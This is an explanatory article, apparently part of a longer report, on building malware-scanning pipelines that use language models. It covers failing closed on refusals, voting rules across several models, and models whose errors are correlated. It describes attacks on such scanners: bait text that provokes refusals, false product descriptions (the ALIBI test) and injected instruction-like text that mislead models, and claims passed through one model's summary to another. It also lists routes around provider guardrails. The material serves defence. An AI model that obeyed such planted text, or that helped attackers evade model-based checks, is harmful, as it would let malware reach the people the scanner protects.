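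Attackers can change these rates. If bait becomes more common in malware, refusals will become stronger evidence of malware. But attackers could also try to make refusals less informative by spreading bait in harmless files.

### The cost of failing closed

The main objection to failing closed is that it stops legitimate work. In the example above, the pipeline would hold 196 harmless files out of every 10,000. A held update can delay a software release, and a hospital may need a held attachment that day. During an outage at the model's provider, the scanner would hold every file.

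Whether to hold an unanswered sample depends on how the harm from releasing malware compares with the harm from delaying a harmless file. If a refused sample has a 23% chance of being malicious, there are about 3.3 harmless files for each malicious one, so holding refused samples is worthwhile if releasing one malicious file does more than 3.3 times as much harm as delaying one harmless file. For samples that went unanswered because of an outage, the chance is still 2% and the ratio is 49 to 1. A malware infection will often do far more harm than 49 short delays, but perhaps not more than 49 delays of several days. This comparison assumes that the further check eventually reaches the right answer.

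A separate plan for outages therefore makes sense. The pipeline could, for instance, release files that pass all conventional checks and send them to the model once it is available again. Someone should set the plan and a time limit in advance, because improvised exceptions tend to become permanent.

Attackers could also exploit the rule to cause stoppages by getting bait into harmless files, such as in a comment in an open-source project, or by flooding a scanner with baited uploads. Bait in a malicious package is less of a concern, because companies benefit from holding that package. If someone added 1,000 baited files to the 10,000 in the example, the number of held samples could rise from 256 to over 1,200. Such a flood could also exhaust the limits on the fallback model, and Anthropic's API would then return the original refusal. Limits for each sender and separate queues would reduce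 the effect on everyone else. Automatic checks, such as a sandbox, can also settle many cases before they reach a person.

Failing closed doesn't have to stop a whole business. A company that holds a new version of a software package can usually continue with the old one. A short delay also gives others time to find the malware. PyPI quarantined the six Hades packages within half an hour, so a company that held them for an hour would have been safe even if its own checks had all failed. But waiting is also dangerous when an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. A named person should be able to release such an update and record the reason.

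#### Holding, restricting or monitoring

Holding a sample gives the best protection, because the file can't do anything until another check is complete. It suits new programs, scripts and packages, which can do serious damage as soon as they run. A held file needs a person responsible for it and a deadline for the decision. If the deadline passes, the file should go to someone more senior rather than automatically become "clear".

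A company that can't wait may release the file with restrictions. A user could read a document in an isolated viewer with macros switched off, or a developer could test a package on a machine without passwords or internet access. Such restrictions would have stopped the UAC-0099 script from downloading MATCHBOIL, and Hades would have found no access keys to steal. However, malware may do nothing harmful while it is isolated, so a test that finds nothing doesn't justify lifting the restrictions. Some files are also useless without the access that the restrictions remove.

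The third option is to release the file normally and monitor what it does. This causes the least delay but is a form of failing open, since the file runs without having been cleared. It works only if the defenders can detect and undo the damage in time. Data stolen by Hades began to reach the attackers within 20 minutes of the packages' release, and replacing a stolen key doesn't undo what someone has already done with it. Monitoring is therefore a poor choice for a sample that a model has refused to examine. It is easier to justify for a file that missed its model check in an outage, passed the conventional checks and will run on a computer with little access to anything valuable.

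## Combining the verdicts of several models

If one model refuses to examine a sample, the pipeline can send it to another, and a cautious team may send every sample to several models. ESET recommends checking one model's output against others, but doesn't say how to combine their answers. The pipeline needs a combination rule, which turns several verdicts into one decision. Antivirus researchers faced this problem long before language models existed, because antivirus engines often disagree about the same file.

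### Antivirus engines as a precedent

*CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) described a service at the University of Michigan that examined each file with ten antivirus engines and two sandboxes in parallel. A small program on each computer stopped new programs before they ran and sent them to the service. Each engine had its own virtual machine, so malware that broke into one could not easily reach the rest.

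The researchers tested the ten antivirus engines on 7,220 malware samples from one year. The table shows the share of recent malware that at least one engine in a combination detected, averaged over all combinations.

| Number of engines | Malware from the last 3 months | Malware from the last week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| 2 | 87.7% | 77.6% |
| 3 | 92.0% | 84.8% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 88.4% |
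| 10 | 96.7% | 94.4% |

For malware from the last three months, adding a second engine more than halved the misses, while the last six of the ten engines together raised detection by only about three percentage points. Even ClamAV, which had the lowest detection rate of the ten over that period, raised detection by 17.8 points when added to Symantec's engine.

Adding engines also adds false alarms. The researchers collected 12 harmless files that at least one engine had flagged, including printer drivers and password recovery tools. They then raised the number of engines that had to flag a file before the service called it malicious. Five of the 12 false alarms remained with a threshold of two engines, and none remained with a threshold of four. Detection across the whole malware collection fell from 97.7% to 93.9%. Because the researchers picked the 12 files for being false alarms, the test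 can't measure how often harmless files in general would trigger one.

CloudAV also kept a copy of each file and could scan it again when an engine received new signatures. McAfee's engine took an average of 48 days to detect the malware it missed at first but caught later. A pipeline that uses language models could likewise re-examine cleared files when a better model comes out.

VirusTotal leaves its users to decide how many detections are enough to treat a file as harmful. Its *How it works* describes the service as "an aggregator of information". In the example report in *Reports*, 44 of the 60 engines that reviewed a file flagged it as harmful.

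In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues surveyed 115 academic papers that relied on VirusTotal. In 50 of them, a single detection was enough to label a file malicious, and only four required at least half the engines to agree. They then had 65 engines rescan 14,423 files every day for over a year. Engines often changed their verdicts, and more than half of the changes reversed the next day. Any threshold from 2 to 39 engines kept the combined label fairly stable. Thresholds below about 15 gave the best balance between misses and false alarms, except when the harmless files were obfuscated. Requiring nine well-regarded engines to agree that a file was malicious lost about half the detections.

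These thresholds don't carry over to a panel of three language models, where two votes are already a majority. But the trade-off is the same, and it is easy to calculate for a small panel.

### Four combination rules

- **Flag if any model flags:** one malicious verdict is enough.
- **Majority:** the pipeline flags a sample if more than half of the models do.
- **Weighted score:** each verdict adds or subtracts points according to the model's record, and the pipeline flags samples above a set score.
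- **Unanimity to clear:** the pipeline releases a sample only if every model calls it benign, and holds or blocks everything else.

When every model answers either "benign" or "malicious", the first and last of these rules release the same samples. They differ on the remaining samples, because a team that requires unanimity can hold a disputed sample without calling it malware. They can also differ when an answer is missing.

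Suppose that three models each miss 10% of malicious samples and flag 5% of benign ones, and that their errors are independent. If any flag is enough, malware gets through only when all three models miss it:

0.1³ = 0.1%

But a benign sample passes only if none of the three flags it, so the false alarm rate is:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

Under the majority rule, an error requires at least two models to be wrong:

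Misses: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

False alarms: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The majority rule therefore beats a single model on both counts. Flagging on any vote nearly eliminates misses, but almost triples the false alarms.

The assumed error rates are realistic. The ALIBI malware study (Choi, 2026, in *MARS*) tested six models on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs and gave each model the same evidence. Among the Windows programs, the models on average failed to flag 9.2% of the malicious ones and flagged 5.7% of the benign ones. Individual models varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to flag only 2 of 300 malicious programs but flagged 18.5% of the benign ones. Gemma4-31B flagged only 1.7% of the benign programs but failed to flag 23.3% of the malicious ones.

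Counting how many models flag a sample also gives more information than a simple yes or no. The next table applies the 10% and 5% error rates to 10,000 samples, of which 200 are malicious.

| Models that flag the sample | Malicious samples | Benign samples | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 8,402 | 0.002% |
| One | 5.4 | 1,327 | 0.4% |
| Two | 48.6 | 70 | 41% |
| Three | 145.8 | 1.2 | 99% |

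A sample with one flag is less likely to be malicious than a sample that no model has examined (0.4% against 2%), because the two benign verdicts outweigh the flag. The majority rule would release every sample with one flag, including about five malicious ones. Requiring unanimous benign verdicts would catch those five but also hold more than 1,300 harmless files. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the resources the next check needs to classify the held files. A sample with two flags is still more likely to be harmless than malicious, so blocking it permanently without another check would be a mistake.

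#### Weighting the models

A weighted score gives more weight to reliable models. The weights can come from Bayes' rule, which the previous section used for refusals. Here, a flag multiplies the odds that the sample is malicious by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, while a benign verdict divides them by 0.95 / 0.1 = 9.5. Taking logarithms turns these factors into points that can be added. If all the models have the same error rates, the score depends only on the number of flags. If the error rates differ, the weights can differ widely. Based on Choi's Windows results, a flag from GLM-5.2 would multiply the odds by about 91 and one from Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 5.

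These weights are rough, since GLM-5.2's is based on three false alarms among 297 benign programs. Even so, a model's general reputation cannot replace measuring its errors. Zhu and colleagues found that four of the nine well-regarded antivirus engines produced many false alarms on obfuscated harmless files. *Automated Malware Family Classification using Weighted Hierarchical Ensembles of Large Language Models* proposes a weighted combination that needs no labelled training data, but it is designed to sort malware into families. A team deciding whether a file is malicious still needs files already known to be malicious or benign to measure its models' errors.

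Weights are also reliable only if future samples resemble the test files. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed so little of Choi's Windows malware that a benign verdict from it would divide the odds that a file is malicious by more than 100. But ALIBI's false product description misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model in the same family, about most of the malicious files. If the weights come from tests on ordinary malware, one misled model could outvote all the others. It is safer to use a weighted score to decide which held samples to examine first than to let it clear a sample that any model has flagged.

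Choi also tried a finer-grained method, in which the model listed suspicious features and an ordinary program added up points for them. For all six models, this was 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points less accurate than the model's own verdict. But Choi could apply a new scoring policy to the stored lists without calling the models again, even for two models that their provider had withdrawn. Two policies gave the same label in only 49.5% of 9,456 stored cases. A team that stores each model's verdict separately can likewise test a new combination rule before adopting it.

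#### The price of extra votes

Choi estimates that, at assumed token prices, a direct verdict would cost $3.22 to $6.06 per 1,000 files, depending on the model. Any three of the six models would cost about $10 to $13 together. If the pipeline calls them in parallel, it waits only for the slowest, and the models' median response times ranged from 2 to 29 seconds. Choi's evidence was fairly short, so large scripts would cost more.

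If every model must clear a sample before it is accepted as clean, querying the models one after another saves few queries. The pipeline can stop once a model flags a sample, but in the example above, the first model flags only 670 of 10,000 samples, so the other 93% still need a second verdict.

### Models that make the same mistake

The calculation so far assumed that one model's miss says nothing about whether another will miss the same sample. In practice, a sample that is hard for one model is often hard for others too, which makes shared failures more common. For two models that each have miss rate m, the chance that both miss the same malicious sample is:

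m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the models always miss the same samples. The term m² is the joint miss rate if the misses are independent. The joint rate can't be higher than m, so shared failures can add at most m(1 − m), and ρ is the fraction of that maximum they add.

If each model has a miss rate of m = 0.1 and their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the chance that both miss a sample is 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. If the first model misses a sample, the second has a 55% chance of missing it too.

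For three models, the correlation between pairs isn't enough to calculate the combined result. For simplicity, the table assumes that all three react identically to half of the samples and independently to the rest, which gives ρ = 0.5 for every pair. It applies the same assumption to false alarms.

| Rule | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, ρ = 0.5 | False alarms, ρ = 0.5 |
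|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Flag if any of three flags | 0.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 9.6% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 0.7% | 6.4% | 2.9% |

Under this assumption, flagging a sample on any single vote halves the miss rate instead of dividing it by 100. The pipeline would release about 10 of 200 malicious samples, rather than 0.2. Adding models hardly helps, because the miss rate can never fall below 5%. A fourth model would raise the false alarm rate to 11.8% and barely reduce misses.

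CloudAV's results show a similar pattern in antivirus engines. A single engine missed 26.1% of the malware from the last three months. The average pair missed 12.3%, compared with less than 7% if the engines' misses had been independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between their misses, if we treat the engines as alike. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines with such similar labels that they call them "redundant votes" and recommend giving them less weight. In a panel of three models, two near-copies would decide almost every majority vote.

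Calling one model several times is a weaker substitute for a panel of models. Choi ran three models ten times each on the same 30 Windows programs. GLM-5.2's decisions on whether to flag a program were consistent for 27 of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's were consistent for 21. Repeated calls can therefore reduce chance variation, but they can't correct a mistake the model makes every time, such as relying on a false product description.

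Attackers can also change the correlation. Text that exploits a weakness common to many models may make them fail together on a file they would otherwise have judged differently, so a correlation measured on ordinary malware may be too low.

### Voting on the ALIBI files

The ALIBI results allow a partial test of these rules on hostile files. Choi and colleagues did not test voting, so everything below is inferred from their totals for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on the 35 modified Windows files.

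Only Gemini ever returned a "benign" verdict. A pipeline that relied on Gemini alone would have cleared 30 malicious files, whereas one that required a "benign" verdict from a majority or all three models would have cleared none.

The results are less reassuring for a pipeline that releases every file no model calls malicious. It would release between 1 and 15 of the 35 files. Gemini called 4 files malicious, GPT-5.5 Pro 10 and Claude 20. These 34 verdicts cover at most 34 files, so at least one file got no malicious label. If Claude's 20 files included all those the other two models flagged, 15 files would have no such label. If the three models' verdicts were unrelated, the number would be about nine.

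A majority vote could have done worse than the best model on its own. Suppose a pipeline blocks a file when two of the three models call it malicious. At least one of those verdicts must come from Gemini or GPT-5.5 Pro, which gave only 14 malicious verdicts between them. The pipeline would therefore have blocked at most 14 files, while Claude alone would have blocked 20.

If "suspicious" had also counted as a flag, a majority of the models would have flagged at least 32 of the 35 files, because Claude called every file either suspicious or malicious and GPT-5.5 Pro apparently did the same for all but three. How "suspicious" was counted mattered more here than whether flagging a file required a majority or only one model.

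These results depend on which models were on the panel. Three models that reacted like Gemini might have cleared most of the files unanimously. The experiment also included no harmless files, so it can't show how many genuine security products the stricter rules would have held.

### Votes with missing answers

Suppose two of three models refuse to examine a file and the third calls it benign. If the program that counts the votes drops the refusals, the only verdict left is benign. The file then passes a majority vote and even a unanimous one, although two of the three checks failed.

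Adding models can even make such a pipeline less safe. Take the invented numbers from the previous section, in which a model refuses a baited malicious file 80% of the time, calls it malicious 15% of the time and calls it benign 5% of the time. One model has a 5% chance of clearing the file. With three independent models, the chance that at least one says "benign" and none says "malicious" is:

0.85³ − 0.8³ ≈ 10.2%

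The extra models have doubled the attacker's chances. If the pipeline releases every file that no model flags, including files that all three refuse to analyze, the chance that a malicious file gets through is 0.85³, or about 61%. If the pipeline requires two benign verdicts and no malicious one, the chance falls to 0.6%.

VirusTotal's data format avoids part of this problem. According to Google Threat Intelligence's *File Analyses*, "harmless" means that an engine classified the file as not malicious, while "undetected" means that the engine reached no verdict. Timeouts, failures and unsupported file types have their own categories. The results may be incomplete while an analysis is running, so a program should wait for the status "completed" before it counts the votes.

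CloudAV could reach a verdict without waiting for a slow or failed engine. Each organisation set its own quorum, the number of results required. This sensibly kept a broken engine from holding up a computer. With language models, however, the author of the file may have caused the failure, so the quorum has to depend on why an answer is missing.

For a panel of three models, the rule could look like this:

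```
votes = usable verdicts, at most one per model

if at least 2 votes are "malicious":
    state = "blocked"
else if at least 2 votes are "benign"
        and no vote is "malicious" or "suspicious"
        and log has no refusal, block or abstention:
    state = "clear"
else:
    state = "held"
```

A single malicious verdict now holds the sample, whereas the one-model procedure in the previous section blocked it, because the other two models may show that it was a false alarm. The following cases show how the rule works:

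| First model | Second model | Third model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Benign | Benign | Clear |
| Benign | Benign | Timeout | Clear |
| Benign | Benign | Refusal | Held |
| Benign | Refusal | Refusal | Held |
| Malicious | Benign | Benign | Held |
| Malicious | Malicious | Refusal | Blocked |
| Timeout | Timeout | Timeout | Held |

The minimum is a fixed number of verdicts, not a share of the models that answered. This matters most in an outage, when fewer models answer. With the 10% miss rate and independent errors, requiring three benign verdicts lets through 0.1% of malicious samples, requiring two lets through 1%, and requiring only one lets through 10%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, requiring two lets through 5.5%, so a team may prefer to require all three for programs that run with wide access.

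A panel of models can also fail all at once if the models get their input from the same faulty program. In Choi's test, none of the six models gave a usable answer for 11 malicious files, because the shared evidence builder limited the number of strings it passed on but not their length. It produced between 2.9 and 25.2 MB of evidence for each of these files. No benign file failed in this way. A pipeline that treated a missing answer as a lack of detections would have released all 11 malicious files.

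The most accurate model may also be the one that most often fails to answer. When Choi compared only files with usable results, Qwen3.5-397B was right about 99.7% of them. But it had failed to give a usable verdict on 41 of the 1,195 files, more than any other model. A program that ignored those failures would judge the 41 files without anyone noticing that its most accurate model was missing.

### Keeping the models apart

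Each model should judge the sample in a separate call, without seeing the others' verdicts. If the second model sees that the first labelled the sample harmless, it may simply agree. The pipeline would then count the same judgement twice, and the two models' errors would become more correlated.

When one model summarizes a file and a second model decides the verdict from that summary, the attacker's claims can still reach the second model, even if the raw file does not. Suppose a file contains text falsely describing it as part of a security product. The first model may write that the program captures the screen to test its own protection. The second model receives this as another analyst's finding, with no sign that the only source was a string in the file. The summary may also quote a forbidden request, which could trigger the second model's guardrail.

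An ordinary program can count verdicts without reading any prose, so a panel doesn't need a judging model. If a team wants one, perhaps to write a report, it should give that model the verified facts, the separate verdicts and the position of each piece of evidence in the file. The judging model should treat quoted text as untrusted data, as the first model did. The pipeline should prevent the judging model from clearing a sample that the voting rule has held.

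Some systems deliberately let models see each other's work. SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* describes a system for analyzing Mac malware in which agents work in sequence with different reverse engineering tools, and each agent must verify or reject the previous agent's claims. SentinelOne built it because single runs produced unreliable results, including malware capabilities that the model had invented. This approach suits that problem well, because checking with another tool often exposes a false claim about the code. But agreement at the end of the chain doesn't amount to several independent votes, because every agent after the first started from the previous agent's claims.

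ElZemity, Li and Arief (2026), in *Small, Free, and Effective*, tested whether small open models can match large ones by working together. They used a benchmark of questions about sandbox reports and tried four designs:

- a pipeline that first collects evidence and then reasons about it
- a debate in which two agents criticise each other's reasoning
- a general model that consults a model specialised in security
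- a hybrid of the evidence pipeline and the debate

The hybrid, which combined the small models Qwen3-4B and Foundation-Sec-8B, answered 35.30% of the questions correctly. The best specialised security model scored 22.54% on its own, and the best large commercial model scored 34.77%. But Gemini scored 38.22% when it used the same evidence pipeline as the hybrid.

The study therefore makes a good case for careful evidence collection and a weaker one for debate. The hybrid beat the best large model by only half a percentage point, and that model didn't have the pipeline. Getting similar accuracy from two small models is still useful for a company that can't send files to an outside provider. But about two thirds of the answers were wrong, and the questions didn't ask whether files were malicious or benign, so the study can't show how accurate such models' votes would be.

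### Using disagreement

Disagreement between models can reveal an attack that affects some of them more than others. In the ALIBI test, escalating every disagreement between Gemini and Claude would have sent all the files that Gemini called benign for a further check. The models' explanations would also have shown what to check, because one model accepted that the program belonged to a security product and the other doubted it. The next step would be to look for the vendor's signature.

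Choi found a similar difference after inserting text that resembled instructions into the evidence. In the design where a program scores a list of suspicious features, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped flagging 28 of the 44 malicious files it had flagged before. Gemma4-31B stopped flagging 5 of 75, and GLM-5.2 still flagged all 64. When the models gave their verdicts directly, the same text had no clear effect on overall detection.

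Most disagreements have more ordinary causes. In the example with three independent models, about 1,450 of the 10,000 samples produce a split vote, and only 54 of those (3.7%) are malicious, which is less than twice the share among all samples. A split is more informative if the dissenting model rarely raises false alarms, or if its explanation points to something that an ordinary program can verify. A sudden rise in splits is also worth investigating, since attackers could be using a new kind of bait or a provider could have changed its model.

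When models disagree, the pipeline shouldn't keep calling more of them until most classify the file as benign. This gives malware extra chances to pass, as does retrying after a refusal. Another model can add evidence for the analyst, but its benign verdict shouldn't cancel an earlier flag that nobody has explained.

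## Choosing models that do not fail together

A shared failure is an error that several checks make on the same sample for the same reason. In the previous section's example, such failures raised the miss rate from 0.1% to 5.1% in a pipeline that needed three benign verdicts. A team choosing a panel of models therefore needs to know where the models' errors overlap, as well as how accurate each model is.

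### Sources of shared failure

The simplest reason two models fail together is that they are one model sold under two names. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that behaved as if they were. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions in a large test, and they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two, so a buyer would have had no reason to suspect that the second model added almost nothing.

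Models that really are different can still share other parts of the pipeline. Two models from one provider may use the same guardrail, so a single forbidden request in a file can stop both from answering. If they get the same system prompt, a badly worded definition of "suspicious" affects both verdicts. A shared evidence builder can do even more damage. In Choi's malware test, the evidence builder's oversized output left all six models without a usable answer on the same malicious files.

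*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that different vendor names are weak evidence that models are independent, because vendors train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. A security team can't change any of that, but it can vary the prompts and evidence it gives the models.

### Independent programmers with the same faults

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system accepts the result that most of the programs produce. The method relies on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

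Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

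Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. The published test statistic implies that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

The students made the same mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because they copied from each other. For example, more than one student checked for only one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) at which three points lie on a straight line. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

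Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle around three points. The researchers could compare 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

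Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. However, one very poor program caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. A majority vote removes errors that only one program makes but not errors that two of the three share, and the worst trios still failed 419 times.

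Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar limit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the prompt or the programming language. These studies tested writing code rather than judging it, but they suggest that asking a different model helps more than rewording the question to the same one.

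### How similar models' errors are

Kim and colleagues also measured the overlap across many models, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

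These percentages don't apply directly to malware triage, because when the only labels are "malicious" and "benign", two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. A security team needs to know how often both are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that comes closer to this, called CAPA. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest possible excess:

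CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each classify 90% of files correctly. By chance, both would be right on 81% of files and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For yes-or-no verdicts from equally accurate models, the score equals the correlation ρ in the previous section. The full version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

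Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. The study used only multiple-choice questions and doesn't establish why the mistakes become more similar.

Two accurate models can be safer together than two weaker models whose errors are less correlated. If two models each miss 10% of malware and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both miss the same 3.7%. If two better models each miss 5%, both miss the same 2.6%, even with a correlation of 0.5. Each model in the better pair misses half as much malware, but the pair's shared misses are only about 30% lower.

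#### What a panel's votes are worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent models would. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

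Kohli converts the average correlation between models into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of models. Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 count as 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. Three models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 votes. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

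The panel also did no better than its best member, except on one of the three main datasets, where it gained only 0.2 percentage points. Relying on the best member alone would still be risky for malware, because the model that does best on ordinary files may be the one that a new false story misleads. Kohli's task was also unusually ambiguous. The "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and the individual models disagreed with it on 28% to 36% of the items in the main dataset. Verdicts on malware usually have a firmer basis, so a malware panel could be worth more than two votes.

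*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open models judging other models' answers provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. The error correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 between two versions of one model trained identically except for the random starting point, and averaged 0.24 between different models. Using a different model therefore reduced shared errors but did not eliminate them.

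### Evidence from security tasks

In *Digital Camouflage*, Böke and Torka (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to find security flaws in 40 C functions, half of them safe. They then used a compiler tool to obfuscate the code, for instance by adding branches that never run. Obfuscation lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 80% to 52.5%, Gemini's from 67.5% to 57.5% and Claude's from 65% to 60%. Although the paper's title refers to malware detection, the functions were not malware, so the results do not show that models from the three companies fail on the same malware.

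Almost all the damage was in one class of 20 functions. After obfuscation, the three models misjudged 15, 13 and 14 of them. The paper describes these errors as false alarms in one place and as missed flaws in another. It gives no results for individual functions, but with 42 errors spread over 20 functions, at least 11 functions must have been misjudged by two or more models, and at least two by all three.

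That overlap isn't evidence of correlated errors, because models with such high error rates would share many mistakes even if their errors were independent. On average, about 16 functions would be misjudged by at least two models, and about seven of those by all three. The study does show that one obfuscation tool can weaken three companies' models at the same time.

Other security studies also suggest that models differ in useful ways. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on system logs from 51 scenarios, some containing attacks and some only normal activity. The models raised many false alarms, but most rarely raised the same ones. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that models with similar overall scores often disagreed about the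 same code.

A badly chosen voting rule can lose the benefit of these differences. In one of the detection tests in *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025), nine of ten models did better alone than the panel. The panel reported a flaw only if at least 60% of the models found it, so it discarded flaws that only a few models recognised. Combining models also doesn't help with blind spots they all share. *QuiLL* (2025) lists known vulnerabilities that none of its models could explain correctly.

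#### Showing each model different evidence

A team can also make errors less similar by giving each model a different form of the same input. Anand and colleagues found that errors on raw logs overlapped little with errors on a condensed version of the same logs. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026), a model given plain source code raised more false alarms than models given a map of the code's structure, but it also caught flaws that the others missed.

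In a malware pipeline, one model could receive a program's strings and metadata, while another received only its imports and decompiled code. The false product description in the ALIBI attack was stored as text, so leaving out strings would have kept it from the second model. That model would also lose useful clues, such as server addresses, so it should be allowed to flag a file but not to clear one alone.

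### Picking models by their errors

A second model with a lower score can be the better choice if its errors are less correlated with the first model's. Suppose a pipeline clears a file only when both models call it benign, and the first model misses 10% of malware. If the second model also misses 10%, and the two models' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%. If the second model instead misses 15%, but its misses are unrelated to the first model's, the pair misses only 1.5%. The less accurate model is the better choice here, provided it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

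A ranking can't show whether models fail together. In the log-review test mentioned earlier, Cisco Talos compared 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting from Anthropic and OpenAI. The ten highest-scoring combinations all used versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A team that chose its panel from those ten would have relied entirely on one provider's models, with whatever guardrails and training they share.

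Talos gave each combination the same task five times. In each round, four separate reviewers, all using the same model but with different job descriptions, scored how likely the logs were to be synthetic. All the logs were synthetic, so the correct score was 100. A round counted only if all four reviewers delivered a valid report within a limited number of retries. The table shows some of the results.

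| Model and setting | Median score | Range | Time per round | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultra | 96.25 | 95.00–98.00 | 33.7 min | $55.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, High | 87.25 | 70.25–89.50 | 16.9 min | $28.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Low | 73.00 | 57.25–77.50 | 5.8 min | $5.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Low | 58.25 | 46.00–74.00 | 3.2 min | $0.39 |

More reasoning did not reliably improve the score. Luna's score fell with each increase in reasoning, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained eight points between the medium and high settings, then lost 9.5 at the next. The job description also mattered, with "threat hunters" typically scoring five points higher than "detection engineers" using the same model and setting. The test included no real logs, so a model that tended to call everything synthetic would have scored well.

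Some combinations of model and effort setting finished the task too rarely to be scored. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only two of five rounds at the high setting and none at the maximum, because so many of its reports had the wrong format. In early tests of Anthropic's Fable, safeguards blocked all eight attempts at maximum effort. Half of the 20 planned reviews were still missing after retries. Talos recommends recording how often each model gives a usable answer, alongside quality, cost, time and consistency.

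For a panel, the team should also record how often the second model answers when the first one refuses. Two models that each refuse 5% of files may have no refusals in common, or they may refuse exactly the same files, in which case the second model provides no backup.

### Options for a second opinion

A company that wants a second opinion has four main options, which protect against different failures.

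| Option | What changes | What stays the same | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another provider | The model and the guardrail | The prompt, the evidence builder and much of the training data | A second company receives the sample |
| The same model by another access route | Possibly the filters | The model and its mistakes | The team may not know which filters apply |
| Vetted access for defenders | Filters on security topics | The model and filters on other topics | The provider can still block requests |
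| A self-hosted open-weight model | The model, with no provider's guardrail | The prompt, the evidence builder and much of the training data | It needs hardware and specialist staff |

Changing the access route can help with a block, as JFrog's test of Gemini's chatbot and API showed, but it doesn't correct a wrong verdict. Vetted access doesn't either. The programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI run for security professionals can reduce interruptions but don't guarantee an answer. Safeguards blocked most of Talos's attempts to use Fable even though its account was in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

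An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. A company can host it on its own or rented machines. Cisco Talos, arguing against what it calls the "safety penalty", mentions services such as Baseten, Together AI, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry, which can run a customer's chosen model without adding their own refusals. Dedicated machines are often scarce, and Talos warns that using shared ones may bring back the same guardrails.

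#### The Hugging Face investigation

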